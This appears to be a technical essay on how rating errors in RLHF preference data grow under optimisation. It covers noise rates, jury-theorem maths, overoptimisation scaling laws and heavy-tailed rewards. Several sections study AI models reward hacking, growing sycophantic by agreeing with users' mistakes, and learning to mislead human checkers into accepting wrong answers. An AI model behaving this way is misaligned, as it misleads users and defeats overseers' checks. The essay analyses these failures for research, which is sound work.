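The model did surprisingly well with three quarters of its labels replaced with random ones, but not all the random labels were wrong. They ran from −3 to 3, so three in seven ranked the worse answer higher and one in seven was a tie. Replacing 75% of the labels therefore reversed only about 32% of them.

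Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift, in which each affected grade moves one step up or down with equal probability. They found almost no loss even when it affected every label. The name misleadingly suggests a shared rating error, but the shifts had no common direction, and one step can't turn a preference for A into a preference for B. The experiment shows that a reward model can tolerate raters who are vague about how much better an answer is.

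Each added point of noise does more harm as the noise rate approaches 50%. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured this in policies trained with DPO. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, corrupted some of them, and measured how often the trained policy beat its starting point. Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The factor 1 − 2e may explain this, since going from no noise to 10% removes a fifth of the signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes all that is left.

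Training helped even at 45% noise, with win rates above 50%. Gao and colleagues tested three types of noise: random flips, mistakes concentrated on close pairs, and random errors added to each answer's score. All three did similar harm at equal rates, so they concluded that the rate of noise matters and its type doesn't. None of these types made the labels favour a particular kind of answer, so the conclusion doesn't extend to errors that raters share.

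### When most raters are wrong

Human labels can be worse than random. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human preferences with the true reward in two datasets where a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other. The paper treats this as noise, but random choices would contradict the reward only about half the time. Unless the samples were small, the raters probably shared a mistake or were judging something other than what the reward measures. If 60% of labels are flipped, an option that should be chosen 90% of the time is chosen only 42% of the time, and the reward model scores the worse option higher.

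An error rate above 50% is unlikely across a whole language dataset but can easily occur on a single topic. For this reason, *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives each comparison its own flip probability. The formula stays the same, but the error rate e might be 0.1 for a question about cooking and 0.6 for one about drug interactions. More labels would then help on the cooking question but make the results worse on the drug question.

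In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out the effect of adding voters, in what is now called the jury theorem. If n people vote independently and each is right with probability q, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of C(n, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n − k) over every k above n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The result depends heavily on whether q is above or below one half.

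| Chance that each rater is right | Correct majority with 11 raters | Correct majority with 101 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

When most raters are wrong, majority voting also makes the reward model learn the wrong preference more strongly, because the majority label hides how many raters disagreed. Suppose 40% of raters recognise that answer A is right. A reward model trained on every individual vote learns a reward gap between A and the wrong answer of ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. If the developer collects eleven votes on each of many similar pairs and keeps only the majority label, the learned gap is about −1.12. With 101 votes per pair, it is about −3.9.

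However, raters who share instructions, training and working conditions may make correlated errors. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ, n raters reduce random error only as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters would. At a correlation of 0.2, eleven raters reduce it less than four independent raters would, and no number of raters can reduce it more than five independent raters would.

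Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could be one shared cause of mistaken ratings. Workers may rotate between moderating disturbing content and comparing chatbot answers, and strain from the first job might change what they reward in the second. This hypothesis has no data behind it so far.

### Two datasets with the same accuracy

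In two hypothetical preference datasets, every pair has a clearly better answer. In the first, raters have a 70% chance of being right on each pair. In the second, they are right 85% of the time on the 70% of pairs that are easy and 35% of the time on the 30% that are hard, so their overall accuracy is also 70% (0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 35%).

Suppose there are plenty of labels and the reward model can tell easy questions from hard ones.

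| | Dataset one | Dataset two |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rater accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Learned score gap on easy pairs | +0.85 | +1.73 |
| Learned score gap on hard pairs | +0.85 | −0.62 |
| Pairs the reward model ranks correctly | 100% | 70% |
| Held-out rater labels it predicts | 70% | 79% |
| Agreement between two raters | 58% | 68.5% |

The first reward model is far more accurate than its raters because their mistakes cancel out. The second ranks every hard pair backwards, and more labels would only reduce the random variation in its estimates without correcting the ranking.

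A developer using the usual checks would also choose the wrong dataset, since the second does better on both rater agreement and held-out prediction. An expert audit set, broken down by topic, would reveal the problem.

The outcome might be less extreme, because a reward model could learn something general about correctness from the easy pairs and apply it to the hard ones, especially if hard pairs are rare or look much like easy ones. But training on the labels for hard pairs discourages this. A model can also easily recognise subject matter from text, so it can learn one pattern for recipes and another for prescriptions.

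Statisticians see the same problem outside RLHF. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug trial in which three annotators record harmful side effects, and an analyst uses each annotator's records to estimate the drug's effect on them. One annotator made random errors, which pulled the estimate towards zero, to about 0.62. The other two were more accurate overall but missed side effects mainly in one group of patients. The one who undercounted in the treatment group lowered the estimate to 0.37, making the drug look safer than it was, and the one who undercounted in the control group raised it to 1.43.

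### What raters reward when they can't see correctness

Raters who saw no difference between two answers would guess and be right half the time. The raters were right only 35% of the time, so they must have been responding to a visible feature that tends to accompany the wrong answer. In the drug question, reassurance is one such feature, because a correct answer about a dangerous combination can't be reassuring.

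Suppose raters can't judge correctness but choose the more confident answer 65% of the time. A reward model with separate weights for correctness and confidence will fit these labels best with a weight of zero on correctness and about 0.62 on confidence. If it learns the confidence weight as a general rule, it will also give higher scores to confident answers on questions where raters made no mistakes.

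Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confidence misleads raters. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark errors in the answers. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers |
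|---|---|---|
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |

According to the researchers, the cautious answers contained errors about half as often as the authoritative ones, but the crowdworkers reported errors in them three times as often. These figures exclude outright refusals. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors but doesn't explain why crowdworkers reported more.

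Hosking and colleagues knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, and they acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased, but the reversal is large enough that some of it is probably real. Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because anyone can spot repetition by reading carefully, yet crowdworkers found it in 1.2% of the authoritative answers and the researchers found it in 10.5%.

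Answers that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), as did answers with more complex language (0.53). Better answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores. But the hidden instructions changed the tone directly, and the authoritative answers got slightly higher quality ratings, while the cautious ones got the lowest.

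In a separate experiment on 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and factual mistakes lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize refusals well before it learned to penalize factual mistakes.

Asking raters about accuracy separately only partly helps. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They seem to have formed a general impression and let it affect every rating. But raters who went through the list of errors before giving an overall score gave those errors more weight.

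Length has a less consistent effect. Raters in the same study preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Longer answers are often better because they cover more, so a reward model that favours length may score answers to most ordinary questions correctly and still misjudge answer B. The same goes for tidy formatting.

A rater who knows no pharmacology can also see whether an answer agrees with an opinion the user states in the prompt. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. If the patient had written "I assume it's fine if I space them out", answer B would have had another advantage.

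### What the published noise estimates measure

Several researchers have tried to estimate how many labels in public datasets are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give these figures:

| Dataset | Source of the ratings | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and AI | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 3.58% |
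| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 38.97% |
| SHP | Humans | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in these labels with Cleanlab, a software library that looks for labels that are improbable according to a classifier. No experts rechecked the labels, so the tenfold difference between the estimates doesn't establish that HelpSteer's raters were ten times as careful as HH-RLHF's. In the usual procedure, the classifier predicts each example's label after training on other examples. Cleanlab flags an example when the classifier gives a different label a probability at least as high as it typically gives that label on examples that carry it. The estimated noise is the share of examples flagged.

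The datasets also record different kinds of judgement. HelpSteer's raters scored each answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4, while HH-RLHF's raters chose the better of two answers. Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 examples in HH-RLHF, about twice the 161,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues report for its training data, so Pan and colleagues appear to have treated each answer as a separate example, labelled good if a rater chose it and bad otherwise. If both answers in a pair are excellent, one still gets the bad label. A classifier that sees that answer alone will reasonably label it good, even though the rater made no mistake.

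Another method gives a lower figure for the same dataset. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the gap between their scores for the two answers in each pair. In about 25% of the training pairs, the answer that the rater had rejected scored higher on average, even though the models had been trained on those labels. In one such pair, the rater had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice on studying for a test.

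Wang and colleagues then compared the labels in a validation set with the choices of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4's choices matched 95.6% of the labels that the reward models' scores supported most strongly, 54.4% of those where the average gap was near zero, and 16.4% of those the scores opposed most strongly. Reward models trained only on the most doubtful 20% of the training data did worse than chance on the validation set. So the method does seem to find many labels that go against the rest of the data. But GPT-4 isn't an independent expert, and if it tends to favor full paragraphs over short replies, as the reward models do, the match between them partly reflects that shared tendency.

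Many doubtful labels aren't errors. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants help planning a running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. A rater could reasonably choose either. A label can also be flagged because the rater has unusual but legitimate values or knows more than the others. If most raters choose answer B in questions about drug interactions, a pharmacist who correctly chooses answer A will seem to have made a mistake.

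Suppose we clean dataset two above by removing every label that a well-fitted reward model contradicts. This removes the 15% of labels on the easy pairs that are wrong, but on the hard pairs it removes the 35% that are right, leaving only wrong labels. The share removed, 21%, becomes the noise estimate, although the true error rate is 30%. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their filtering method could struggle if noise resembled a systematic pattern in clean data, as it might under adversarial attacks. Honest raters who share a gap in their knowledge would produce the same kind of noise. A low noise estimate like HelpSteer's therefore shows that the labels are predictable, which they would also be if raters had consistently made the same mistakes.

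## How optimisation increases the effect of rating errors

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both favour the answers that the reward model scores highest. An answer can score very highly because it is very good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually both contribute to the top scores. The reward model therefore overrates the selected answers more, on average, than a random sample of the language model's answers. Favouring overrated answers may just waste effort or may make the language model worse, depending mostly on whether those answers also tend to be bad.

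### How much of a higher score is real

We can write an answer's proxy reward as U = X + Z, where X is the answer's true quality and Z is the error in its score, both on the same scale. X and Z vary from answer to answer, and we can set their averages to zero for the answers the model gives before optimisation.

Suppose X and Z are independent and normally distributed, and let k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)). Then X − kU has zero covariance with U, because Cov(X, U) and k · Var(U) both equal Var(X). For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so an answer's score carries no information about X − kU, which averages zero. The expected quality of an answer that scores u is therefore ku:

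E[X | U = u] = u · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Best-of-n sampling selects outputs by score alone, so on average a share k of the gain in score is a gain in quality and the rest is an increase in error. The share is the same for training with a KL penalty, because the optimal policy raises average quality by Var(X)/β and average error by Var(Z)/β.

To put numbers on this, we need the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give it as about 1.77 for sixteen draws (1.766 to one more place). Multiplying by the standard deviation of U gives the expected score of the best of sixteen answers, and multiplying that by k gives its expected quality. With Var(X) fixed at 1:

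| Variance of the error | Rise in proxy reward | Rise in true quality | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 9 | 5.58 | 0.56 | 10% |

The noisiest reward model produces the largest rise in its own score, so a developer who compared reward models by that rise would pick the worst one. Quality still rises in every row. Independent error of this kind doesn't make optimisation reduce quality, but it can make optimisation very inefficient. With an error variance of 9, it takes about 15,000 draws to gain the 1.25 points that the better reward model achieves with 16.

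Hu and Tang point out that animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. They also measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. The final score overstated accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Most of that error came from small samples, so using more questions reduced it.

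### When a higher score means a worse answer

Now let quality and error be related. Cov(X, U) becomes Var(X) + Cov(X, Z), and the expected quality of an answer that scores u becomes

E[X | U = u] = u · (Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / Var(U)

If Var(X) = 1, Var(Z) = 4 and their correlation is −0.6, worse answers tend to be more overrated. The covariance is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2, and the variance of U is 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6. With best-of-16, the developer sees the proxy reward rise by about 2.85, which is more than in the second row of the table, but true quality falls about 0.22 below its level without optimisation.

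The sign of the numerator determines whether quality rises or falls. Quality falls when Cov(X, Z) is below −Var(X), which means that each point of lost quality comes with more than one extra point of overrating on average. This can happen only if the error varies more than the quality does. If the error variance is 4 times the quality variance, the correlation has to be below −0.5. If it is 9 times the quality variance, the correlation only has to be below −0.33. So when a model's answers to some type of question are all fairly similar in quality, a weak negative correlation can be enough to make quality fall.

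If raters can't see quality at all, an answer with a hidden mistake gets the same score as one without it. The mistake lowers quality, X, and raises the rating error, Z, by the same amount. Cov(X, Z) is then −Var(X), and selecting for high scores doesn't change average quality. If anything also makes flawed answers more attractive to raters, selection lowers average quality. Hiding an error often has this effect, because raters can mark down an answer that admits a doubt or a gap, so the answer that hides it is worse but scores higher.

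The drug question is a small example. Suppose answer A, the correct warning, has a quality of 1 and answer B, the friendly reassurance, has a quality of −1, while the reward model scores them 0 and 0.85. The errors (score minus quality) are −1 for A and +1.85 for B. Moving from A to B raises the error by 2.85 points, more than the 2 points by which it lowers quality.

The factual-error counts from Hosking and colleagues fit the same pattern. The authoritative answers were 12.1 points less accurate than the cautious ones on the researchers' own checks, but crowdworkers overestimated their accuracy by 17 points more, or about 1.4 points for each point of accuracy lost. A reward model that learned factual accuracy from those crowdworkers would favour the authoritative style, even though it had more mistakes. However, this compares only two styles on one quality, and a real reward model also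 responds to qualities that crowdworkers judge well.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The calculations so far assume that extreme errors are very rare, as they are in a normal distribution. If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, a few answers can get scores that are far too high. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly, as t grows, than any exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0. Incomes and financial losses often have heavy-tailed distributions.

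Developers usually limit the damage from reward model errors with a KL penalty, which according to Lambert is still the most popular such constraint in 2026. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this penalty can fail completely when the error is heavy-tailed. Their first theorem is that for any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another with an average as high as you like and a KL divergence from the first as small as you like.

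The construction shifts a small probability, c/t, onto outcomes above a high threshold t. This raises the average by at least about c, because a c/t chance of an outcome larger than t contributes more than c. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the log of the factor by which those outcomes have become more common.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, a heavy-tailed distribution, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. If the policy changes to produce them once in a thousand answers, the average score rises by about 1.5, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013. If errors were normally distributed, producing them that often would require a KL divergence of about 500, because errors that large would originally have been far rarer. A KL penalty would therefore easily prevent the change if errors were normally distributed, but would barely discourage it if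 they were heavy-tailed.

A later theorem in the paper extends this to language models, showing that some policies have enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the starting model, but true quality no better than that model's. "Catastrophic" refers to this lack of improvement, so the term is slightly overstated, since the model doesn't get worse. Kwa and colleagues got a similar result without a KL penalty by considering only answers that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, expected quality may rise with the threshold at first but eventually returns to its original average, because nearly all extreme scores come from extreme errors.

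They also proved that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without bound. The normal case above is an example.

To see whether reward scores are light-tailed or heavy-tailed in practice, the paper examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The paper also describes a search for token sequences that would get unusually high scores from Starling. A policy that put the best of these in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 and an average score only about 0.02 higher, which is too small a gain to justify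 that much divergence.

This is decent evidence that heavy tails weren't a problem for those two reward models. A score can be light-tailed even when its error isn't, but Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual. They couldn't search all possible sequences, and a stronger search might find worse ones. The theorems show that bad low-KL policies exist, but they don't show that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing.

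In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to outcomes whose probability has risen by a large factor. In the example above, where errors over 1,000 became a million times more common, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 6.9, while the KL divergence is 0.013. Their experiments used artificially heavy-tailed rewards and attacks on the reward model, so the results support the mathematics but don't show that ordinary reward models need the change.

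Independence is the less plausible of the two reassuring assumptions, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. In their example, the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Quality has a standard normal distribution. The reward model is perfect on answers more than one point from the average, but its errors on the middling answers have a variance of 4. Nearly all the answers with extreme scores are then middling ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of expected quality at 0, but it should be 1, because the better middling answers need a smaller error to reach a given score. Even with this correction, expected quality stays at or below 1 however hard the developer optimises, although the reward model isn't biased against any kind of answer.

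### Measuring the rise and fall

Overoptimisation means training past the point where a rising proxy reward still improves the intended target. The founding experiment on it is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true quality at every stage of training would have taken a huge number of human ratings, so the researchers replaced the human raters with the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

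The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

- for best-of-n sampling, d · (a − b · d)
- for reinforcement learning, d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a is the rate at which quality first improves, and b is how quickly the improvement turns into harm. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to the original data.

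Larger proxies and more labels both gave higher gold scores. Proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of labels helped substantially, but training four times on the same labels didn't help. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

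Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same improvement. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. They also found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. They warn that the penalty result might be sensitive to training settings.

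The main limitation is that the experiment treated the gold model's scores as the truth. The labels therefore contained no rater error, and every mistake came from the proxy's imperfect learning. If the gold model had given higher scores to reassuring answers about drug interactions, the gold score would have kept rising as the advice got worse. The researchers state that their setup leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. The experiment therefore shows how much damage one source of error can do, and training on non-expert ratings adds a second, the raters' own mistakes. The gold and proxy models also belonged to the same family, and the researchers note that correlation between reward models might prevent the results from applying to real raters.

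### Why the curve turns down

Under the normal model at the start of this section, quality either always increases with the score or always decreases, so the model can't produce a rise followed by a fall. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI draw the same conclusion and attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers might be reliably better in the training data but stop being better at lengths the data never reached. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails, also think the decline came from a dependence between error and quality.

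Suppose 99% of a model's answers are ordinary, and their quality and rating error are independent, each with a variance of 1. The other 1% are persuasive and wrong, with a quality of −2 and a score of 7, which ordinary answers almost never reach.

| Answers drawn | Chance of a persuasive wrong answer | Average proxy reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.67 | 0.62 |
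| 16 | 15% | 3.17 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 47% | 5.06 | −0.08 |
| 256 | 92% | 6.77 | −1.69 |

With few draws, selecting the highest-scoring answer mainly picks out better ordinary answers. As the number of draws grows, at least one persuasive wrong answer is likely to appear, and such an answer is always selected when present. The correlation between score and quality across the starting model's answers is fairly high, at 0.53, so a developer who checked only a random sample would have little reason to worry.

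Researchers have found the same thing in trained systems. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested agents in four simulated environments and found that they pursued the proxy at the expense of the true reward. The two rewards were negatively correlated in only one of the four. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true one under the starting policy, and reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. By that definition, the last two rows of the table are reward hacking and the third isn't, although some of its answers are terrible.

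Not every imperfect proxy produces a curve of this shape. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions that best-of-n meets, true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. This helps a developer who can measure true quality, because a single peak is easy to search for. A developer whose only measurements come from the raters whose mistakes caused the problem will find the wrong peak or none.

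### What more data changes

The OpenAI experiment didn't find a clean rule for how the number of labels affects overoptimisation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, K or log M. Their reasoning is based on the expected maximum of N normal draws, which grows like √(2 log N). M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, so they can't support more selection than choosing the best of 2M. The result implies that K should grow in line with log M, because a smaller K would leave some improvement unused and a larger one would mean optimising on errors.

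The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely. The curve is very flat, since increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

They then added random errors to the labels, most often on close pairs, so that 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the gold model's. The same pattern appeared, with a slightly looser fit. For the smallest proxy, a curve in plain log M fitted the noisy results slightly better, so the exact formula isn't settled. The broader finding is consistent with how random flips affect a reward model, but the noise was independent from label to label, and the gold standard was again a model. Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences as future work.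 If raters share a mistake, a developer who treats a larger M as a reason to optimise harder will optimise harder for that mistake.

Collecting fresh labels during training can slow overoptimisation, but it has a similar limitation, since new labels only correct errors that the raters can see. New labels help because they cover the unusual answers that the policy has begun to give. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting training into k rounds with a newly trained reward model in each would add b · d · log k to the final gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on updated feedback slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time. It also reports that DPO overoptimises, despite having no separate reward model.

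### How a shared bias grows

The work discussed so far mostly treats rating error as a number attached to each answer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace one behaviour from the raters to the trained policy. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, but their main formula applies to any behaviour.

Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Because the optimal policy under a KL penalty weights each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), the new frequency of the behaviour is the average of g · exp(r/β) divided by the average of exp(r/β), both taken over the starting policy's answers. Subtracting the old frequency gives

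change in frequency = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

So a behaviour becomes more common if and only if it is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward under the starting policy. Best-of-n has an equivalent formula, which replaces the exponential with the answer's rank in the reward distribution, raised to the power n − 1. With a KL penalty, the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's starting frequency. A model that almost never shows the behaviour at the start will therefore learn little of it unless the optimisation is very strong.

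The exponential matters because it gives extra weight to the few highest scores. Suppose half of the answers are correct and score 1. The other half are flawed, and 95% of these score 0, while the remaining 5% are persuasive and score 3. The correct answers average 1 and the flawed ones 0.15. With β at 1, the share of flawed answers falls from 50% to 42%, but with stronger optimisation it rises, to 74% at a β of 0.5 and 99% at 0.25. Shapira and colleagues prove that the effect of optimisation can reverse in this way. A developer who got good results from mild optimisation therefore couldn't assume that more of it would help.

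The raters' bias towards agreement can be measured as the log-odds that they prefer an answer that agrees with the user's mistake over one that corrects it, averaged over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly and there are plenty of labels, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers. When it is positive, mild optimisation makes the model more sycophantic. If the formula fits only approximately, the same conclusion holds as long as the bias is large enough compared with the formula's error.

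Agreeing answers can win most of the votes and still get a lower average score from the reward model. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine tenths of these pairs and only 1% of the time in the rest, perhaps because those answers flatter the user too crudely. They win 54% of all votes, but their average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, so the reward model scores them slightly lower on average.

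Random rating errors can shrink this gap but can't create one. That requires raters to err in the same direction, and Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why they might. Raters may like an answer that supports the user, even when they know the user is wrong, or they may hold the same mistaken belief themselves. The second can happen when raters lack expertise. A rater who also thinks that spacing out the doses makes the combination safe will see the correct answer as mistaken. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias would be worst when the same people write the prompts and rate the answers, because they would be judging their own misconceptions.

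Their experiments start with the reward model instead. They used factual questions with a wrong suggestion or a challenge added, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored them all with open reward models trained on human preferences. The supportive answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

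They then split the prompts by the direction of this gap and ran best-of-n sampling with a different language model. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on those where it had favoured correction. The language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The evidence is strongest for the prediction of direction, because the researchers measured the gap on answers from other models. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain, because the two instructions may have produced answers that differed in tone as well as agreement. The researchers acknowledge that the reward models could have been responding to an encouraging style. The figure also means that the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, where optimisation would help. Nobody measured the raters behind these reward models, so only the theorems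 support the link from human bias to the reward gap.

### Errors that do no harm

A reward model can give every answer the wrong score and still be safe to optimise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. The proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n returns the answer with the highest true reward. In the notation above, Z is constant, so its covariance with any other variable is zero.

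The constant can even differ between prompts. If raters overrate every cardiology answer by two points, the error cancels when they compare two answers to the same question, so it doesn't affect the preference labels. Doubling every score is almost as harmless. Best-of-n still picks the same answers, and training with a KL penalty behaves as if the developer had halved β, so it optimises more strongly but for the same qualities.

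The effect of a rating error depends on which answers it affects as well as on its size. If a reward model confuses the worst answer with the second worst, best-of-16 is unaffected, because it would have returned neither. An error on answers that the policy almost never gives is also harmless until training or a larger n makes those answers reachable. Wahi argues that staying close to the starting policy is not always safer. A policy can move a long way in a direction where the scores remain accurate, or a short way onto a badly overrated answer that it already gave occasionally.

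Some errors may even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which most RLHF uses, and sorts errors into harmful, benign and beneficial. Its central theorem is that during training a policy can move towards answers with a mediocre reward and stay near them for an arbitrarily long time. An error that scores such answers too low can prevent this. In the drug question, a mediocre answer might tell the patient only to read the leaflet. If the reward model wrongly scored this as badly as answer B, the policy could learn to give answer A sooner. The proof covers a simplified kind of policy. An error's category also depends partly on the policy's starting point, so the same error in the same reward model could help one model and harm another.

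## What trained models show about optimising weak human judgement

Most experiments on overoptimisation use a second model in place of human raters, so they can't show whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models on rewards meant to imitate human judgement, then asked human raters to check answers from before and after the training. The raters accepted many more wrong answers from the models after training. A 2026 critique found serious faults in the training set-up.

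### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems with an average of about 34 unit tests each. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

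The researchers trained two reading models, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the general one from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. They based this rule on a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two raters' verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and the raters' verdicts.

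Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then checked the models' work, along with 10 engineering and computer science students who had experience in Python. They had three minutes to check a reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own tests. They didn't know which model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

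| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison uses the same questions. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points on reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming. With the task-specific reward, raters judged the trained model's answers less accurately than a coin toss would, partly because the researchers counted an unsure rater as rejecting the answer.

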